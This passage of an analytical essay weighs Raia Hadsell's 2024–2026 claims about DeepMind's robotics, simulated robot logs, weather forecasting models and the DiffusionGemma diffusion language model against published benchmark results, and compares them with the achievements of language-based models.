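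Google has since replaced both halves. On 30 July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a new reasoning model that is better at following video and coordinating several robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published the same day, introduced control of the whole body, "from feet to fingertips". *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) followed on 10 November with the latest vision-language-action model.

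DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the results:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Depending on the task, the success rate rose by 30 to 100% relative to the earlier model, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. On a Mercedes-Benz production line, the model succeeded 96% of the time. This is fast progress for a field that was supposedly a decade behind. Still, a 96% success rate means 40 failures in every thousand attempts, enough to matter in a factory, and the robots were less reliable with a dustpan than most adults are. Hadsell wants machines that could take on any task a person can do, and those are some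 way off.

### Simulated robot logs

The boldest claim in the June summary is that nobody can tell real robot logs, the records of what a robot saw and did, from simulated ones. Air Street Press, which belongs to an investment firm, attributes the claim to Hadsell but paraphrases her. The only words it quotes from her on robotics are "for free", which describe the improvement that comes from pooling generated data with data from other kinds of robot. "Free" presumably means without extra hours on a real robot, since generating the data takes a lot of computing power. The summary leaves out how long the logs were, who compared them, and how often they guessed wrong.

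Even if the claim is true, a simulation that looks real can still train a robot badly. A video of a hand lifting a full mug looks much like one of a hand lifting an empty mug, but the hand has to grip the full mug harder. A model could get every pixel about right, and a robot trained on its output could still drop the full mug. The better test would be to train one copy of the control model on real logs and another on simulated logs, then compare them on a real robot doing tasks that neither had practised.

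Published results support a more modest conclusion. DeepMind (2021) found that combining simulated and real-world data could teach a robot arm to stack awkwardly shaped objects, but left handling new objects as an open problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the robotics company Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the complexity of physical environments. The DeepMind result predates Genie, and a model that learns from real video may avoid some of the errors of a hand-built simulator. But if details still drift in Genie 4, long simulated logs can probably be distinguished from real ones. Short ones may well pass for real, and adding them to real data is likely to help, which is enough to support the "for free" remark.

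Simulated logs may also make Hadsell's old question about reward less pressing. A world model predicts what a robot will see after an action, but something else has to judge whether the outcome was good. With logs of successful attempts, a robot can instead learn to imitate the recorded actions, much as a language model learns to produce the next word. That stage of training needs no reward, although someone still has to pick out the successes.

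## Scaling, reasoning and learning beyond language

In 2024 Hadsell still expected gains from scaling. She wrote in the abstract of her May keynote at ICLR that "we've yet to hit the ceiling of scaling dividends", but she did not write that scaling would be enough for AGI.

Brandt, a doctoral student, summarises Hadsell's talk in *ICLR 2024 Review*, an account of the conference. Hadsell thought the heyday of reinforcement learning was over, because learning from scratch is extremely hard and the resulting agents don't generalise well enough. She thought the best way forward was to put many agents to work in the real world, which is noisier and more complex than a simulation. She also asked whether future systems should be "multitudes or monoliths", and pointed out that a multitude of models can train on different kinds of hardware.

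Developers still use reinforcement learning, but often on models that have already learned from text. DeepMind did so with DiffusionGemma, the model Hadsell presented in June 2026. This doesn't contradict her 2024 objection, which was to learning from scratch.

In October 2024 Hadsell spoke about overlooked AI breakthroughs in science at TEDAI, a conference in Vienna. Envisioning's *Elephants in the Room (075)*, an attendee's newsletter, mentions better hurricane forecasts and a "digital twin" of the Earth, a simulation for studying how people affect the planet.

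### The argument against concentrating on language

The complaint about overlooked science later became a general argument. In December 2025 Hadsell gave a lecture at Edinburgh called "Beyond chatbots". Its abstract, in the University of Edinburgh's *Distinguished Lecture* (2025), credits models like those behind chatbots with a "profound ability to model many complex systems beyond language". She made the full argument at the Research and Applied AI Summit in June 2026. In the summary by Air Street Press, the host, it runs roughly as follows:

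1. A large model trained on enough data from a complex system learns the patterns underlying that system.
2. Language is one such system.
3. Weather, biology, simulated worlds and physical movement are others. The data already exists, but researchers have barely begun to build the models.
4. Almost all of the field's attention goes to language.
5. This is a waste, and the next decade of progress will come from the other systems.

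The first three steps support the view that good models of other systems are possible. To conclude that the field is wasting its effort, Hadsell also needs to show that an extra researcher or computer chip would achieve more if put to work on those models. Her remark that they have barely been built partly supports this, because early progress in a new area is often easy.

Hadsell also treats language as one system among several, although people use language to describe all the others. A model trained on text picks up some meteorology and biology, whereas a weather model learns no language. Some fields also have less data than others. Forecasters have decades of weather records, but robot data is still scarce.

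In her April 2026 talk at AI Engineer Europe, Hadsell said her unit looks for "root nodes", deep problems whose solutions make many other problems easier, and added, "we're not gonna waste time on the leaves". A good model of the atmosphere, for example, could improve flood warnings, flight planning and the running of wind farms. But language may be the largest root node by this standard, since the same language model can write software, translate a contract and tutor a child.

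Hadsell said the theme of that talk was "things that are not directly language models". Her first example was Gemini Embedding 2, an embedding model, which turns each input into a list of numbers so that related inputs get similar lists. It handles text, images, video and sound together, so someone can search a collection of videos with a written question. She compared it to "Jennifer Aniston cells", small groups of neurons that respond to one person whether you see her, hear her or read her name. But the model is "derived from Gemini", and Hadsell credited Gemini for the embedding model's knowledge of the world, so work on language contributed to this example.

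### Weather forecasting

Hadsell's strongest example is weather. DeepMind began working on it after a scientist at the Met Office, Britain's weather agency, asked her whether AI could predict rainfall better than physics-based models. The team had forty years of global data to train its models on.

Its GraphCast model represents the atmosphere as a network of points surrounding the Earth, from the ground to the lower stratosphere. The model takes in about a hundred variables, such as wind speed, temperature and humidity, and predicts their values a short time later. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next.

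Hadsell showed GraphCast's forecast for Hurricane Lee, which accurately predicted nine days ahead where the storm would hit Nova Scotia. The best physics-based models managed this only six days ahead. The extra three days would matter a great deal to people preparing, but one storm in a demonstration can't establish how much warning GraphCast gives on average. Hadsell placed the storm in late 2024, but it happened in September 2023. She also gave GraphCast's range as 15 days, when the published figure is 10.

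The results for its successor, GenCast, are stronger evidence. GenCast produces a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of a single one. If a storm comes ashore in 10 of 50 forecasts, the estimated chance of landfall is about 20%. DeepMind compared GenCast with ENS, the ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,320 targets. Each target was one variable at one forecast length, such as temperature five days ahead. GenCast did better on 97.2% of them. It was trained on data up to 2018 and tested on data from 2019, so none of the test data had been used in training.

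Hadsell said that GenCast was more accurate "97% of the time", which sounds like 97% of individual forecasts. But a model can be slightly more accurate on average for nearly every target and still be less accurate on many days. She also said that it made a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. That is the time for a single run, so 50 runs would take 6 hours and 40 minutes on one chip, or eight minutes on 50 chips.

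DeepMind's more recent model, FGN, learns to predict the track and wind speed of cyclones directly. With earlier models, forecasters had to run a separate program to find the cyclones in the predicted weather.

Results from the 2026 hurricane season support Hadsell's optimism. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (September 2026) compared DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, AFP (November 2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

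### Separate successes and general intelligence

These results are good evidence that the same basic recipe works on very different kinds of data, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence, which requires a single system to do many things. GraphCast, for example, can't read a sentence or plan a journey. Legg's minimal AGI wouldn't need to forecast a hurricane from raw atmospheric data, because people can't typically do that. An AGI also wouldn't need to have learned the weather itself, since it could run GraphCast as a tool, as a human forecaster does.

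The separate successes would be stronger evidence of progress toward general intelligence if learning about one system helped a model learn about another. For instance, a model trained on atmospheric data might need less data to predict ocean currents. Hadsell's weather examples don't test this. The closest cases are in robotics, where data from one robot can help train another and Genie's simulated worlds provide extra practice.

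Air Street Press reports that DeepMind sees world models as central to the path to AGI, but does not say the same about weather models. Hadsell said her unit chose problems such as weather because it wants to "solve problems that are worth solving". Better hurricane warnings are worth pursuing whether or not they bring AGI closer.

### Revising a whole block of text

In June Hadsell also criticised the way most language models write. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time, each depending on those before it. A token is a word or part of a word. The model splits the probability of a text with L tokens into a product:

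p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The formula is exact, so in principle a left-to-right model can produce any text. But in practice it has to choose each token after a fixed amount of computation, and it can't change it later.

DiffusionGemma, which DeepMind released less than 48 hours before the summit, works differently. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the researchers started with an ordinary autoregressive model, Gemma 4. They replaced random tokens in ordinary text and trained the network to recover the originals. The finished model writes in five steps:

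1. It reads the prompt and starts with a block of 256 random tokens.
2. It makes a prediction for every position at once, drawing on the text both before and after that position.
3. It keeps the tokens it is confident about and replaces the rest with new random ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until its predictions settle, which takes about 12 rounds on average and at most 48.
5. It fixes the block and begins the next one.

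The model can change even a token that it kept in the previous round. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports early evidence of "non-chronological reasoning", which does not follow the order of the text. But the model can't revise a block once it is final, so it still writes the blocks of a long answer from left to right.

In Hadsell's demonstration, DiffusionGemma produced a wrong answer in the first round, revised it in the second and had a correct, consistent block by the third. Air Street Press adds that an autoregressive model "cannot do that". Such a model cannot change tokens it has already generated, but it can still correct a mistake in later text.

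The technical report gives an example of this. The researchers asked both models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, and then corrected its answer to −25. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 before showing any text, so its final answer was tidier. The test was hard for Gemma 4 because the prompt required the answer first and the researchers had switched off its "thinking" mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering.

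### Sudoku

Hadsell gave sudoku as an example of a task that suits left-to-right models badly, because solving a puzzle means reasoning across the whole grid at once. An autoregressive model sees all the clues in the prompt, but it must fill in the top-left cell before it has worked out the rest, unless it first writes out some reasoning.

Written reasoning did not help the leading models of 2025 much with sudoku. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and none solved a puzzle. The reasoning models worked more systematically than the others but "lack the flexibility to revise incorrect inferences", and they were so slow that they attempted only ten puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists 0% for every large reasoning model on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, but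 takes those scores from earlier papers. Neither result shows how the models of late 2026 would do. A model that can run code could also solve any ordinary sudoku with a short program that guesses and backtracks.

Diffusion doesn't solve the problem by itself either. DiffusionGemma solved 0% of sudokus as released. After the researchers fine-tuned it on puzzles, it solved 84.4% and needed about 11 rounds instead of 41. They compared only one model before and after training, so the result doesn't show how well an autoregressive model would do with the same practice. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search in Generation Order* (2026) reports that two older diffusion models, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, did no better than random guessing even on a 4×4 grid.

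A small specialised network gives Hadsell better support. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a sudoku solver with 800,000 weights that keeps a list of possible digits for each cell and repeatedly crosses some off. It solved 99.999% of 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. When the researchers limited it to one pass over the grid per step instead of 16, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 48%. Repeated passes over the grid do seem to suit sudoku, but this network can't hold a conversation.

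### What DiffusionGemma gives up

DiffusionGemma can also generate text from left to right, so the technical report could compare both methods using the same weights. All scores below were measured with thinking mode on.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
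| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Diffusion is about five times as fast as Gemma 4 and loses almost no accuracy on school mathematics. On the competition problems, however, the same network scores 15 points higher when it writes from left to right. The speed advantage disappears once about 32 people are using the model at once, and the model occasionally gets stuck repeating a word. In its *DiffusionGemma* announcement, Google recommends the standard Gemma 4 when quality matters most.

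This isn't a fair test of what diffusion could achieve, because the researchers adapted an existing autoregressive model, trained it only briefly for diffusion and then optimised it for speed. The resulting model also writes shorter answers, which leaves less room for reasoning. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, scored 91.7 on AIME, slightly above Gemma 4.

Being able to write in any order may hurt diffusion models on some problems. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compared different ways of running these models on GSM8K. Every model scored 3 to 46 points higher when it fixed tokens only at the left edge of the unfinished text than when it could fix later tokens before earlier ones. Fixing several tokens at a time instead of one changed scores by at most two points.

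### What language-based models achieved in 2026

The strongest evidence against Hadsell's argument comes from models built chiefly on language. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). It withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). If these models write from left to right, as OpenAI's earlier GPT models do, then being unable to erase a token does not greatly hinder hard reasoning.

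ARC-AGI-3 is a more surprising case, because it tests an ability that one might have expected to need training far beyond language. It puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments without explaining the rules, so the system has to learn by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the environments and that leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

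The attention that produced these results was probably not wasted. Language-based models might even be the fastest route to Hadsell's own goals, if they become good enough at research to build the weather and biology models themselves.

Her argument is still strong where the information was never in text. Next week's wind speeds, for example, are not in any document, and DeepMind's hurricane forecasts came from models trained on atmospheric data. Mathematics suits language-based models unusually well because a proof is a text and a computer can often check it. ARC-AGI-3's environments are also digital and lack the friction and weight that make robotics hard.

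She may also be right that other fields get too little attention, even if language deserves most of what it gets. Decades of global weather data already existed when the Met Office scientist asked Hadsell the question. Biology may have similar records that nobody has yet used to train a large model.
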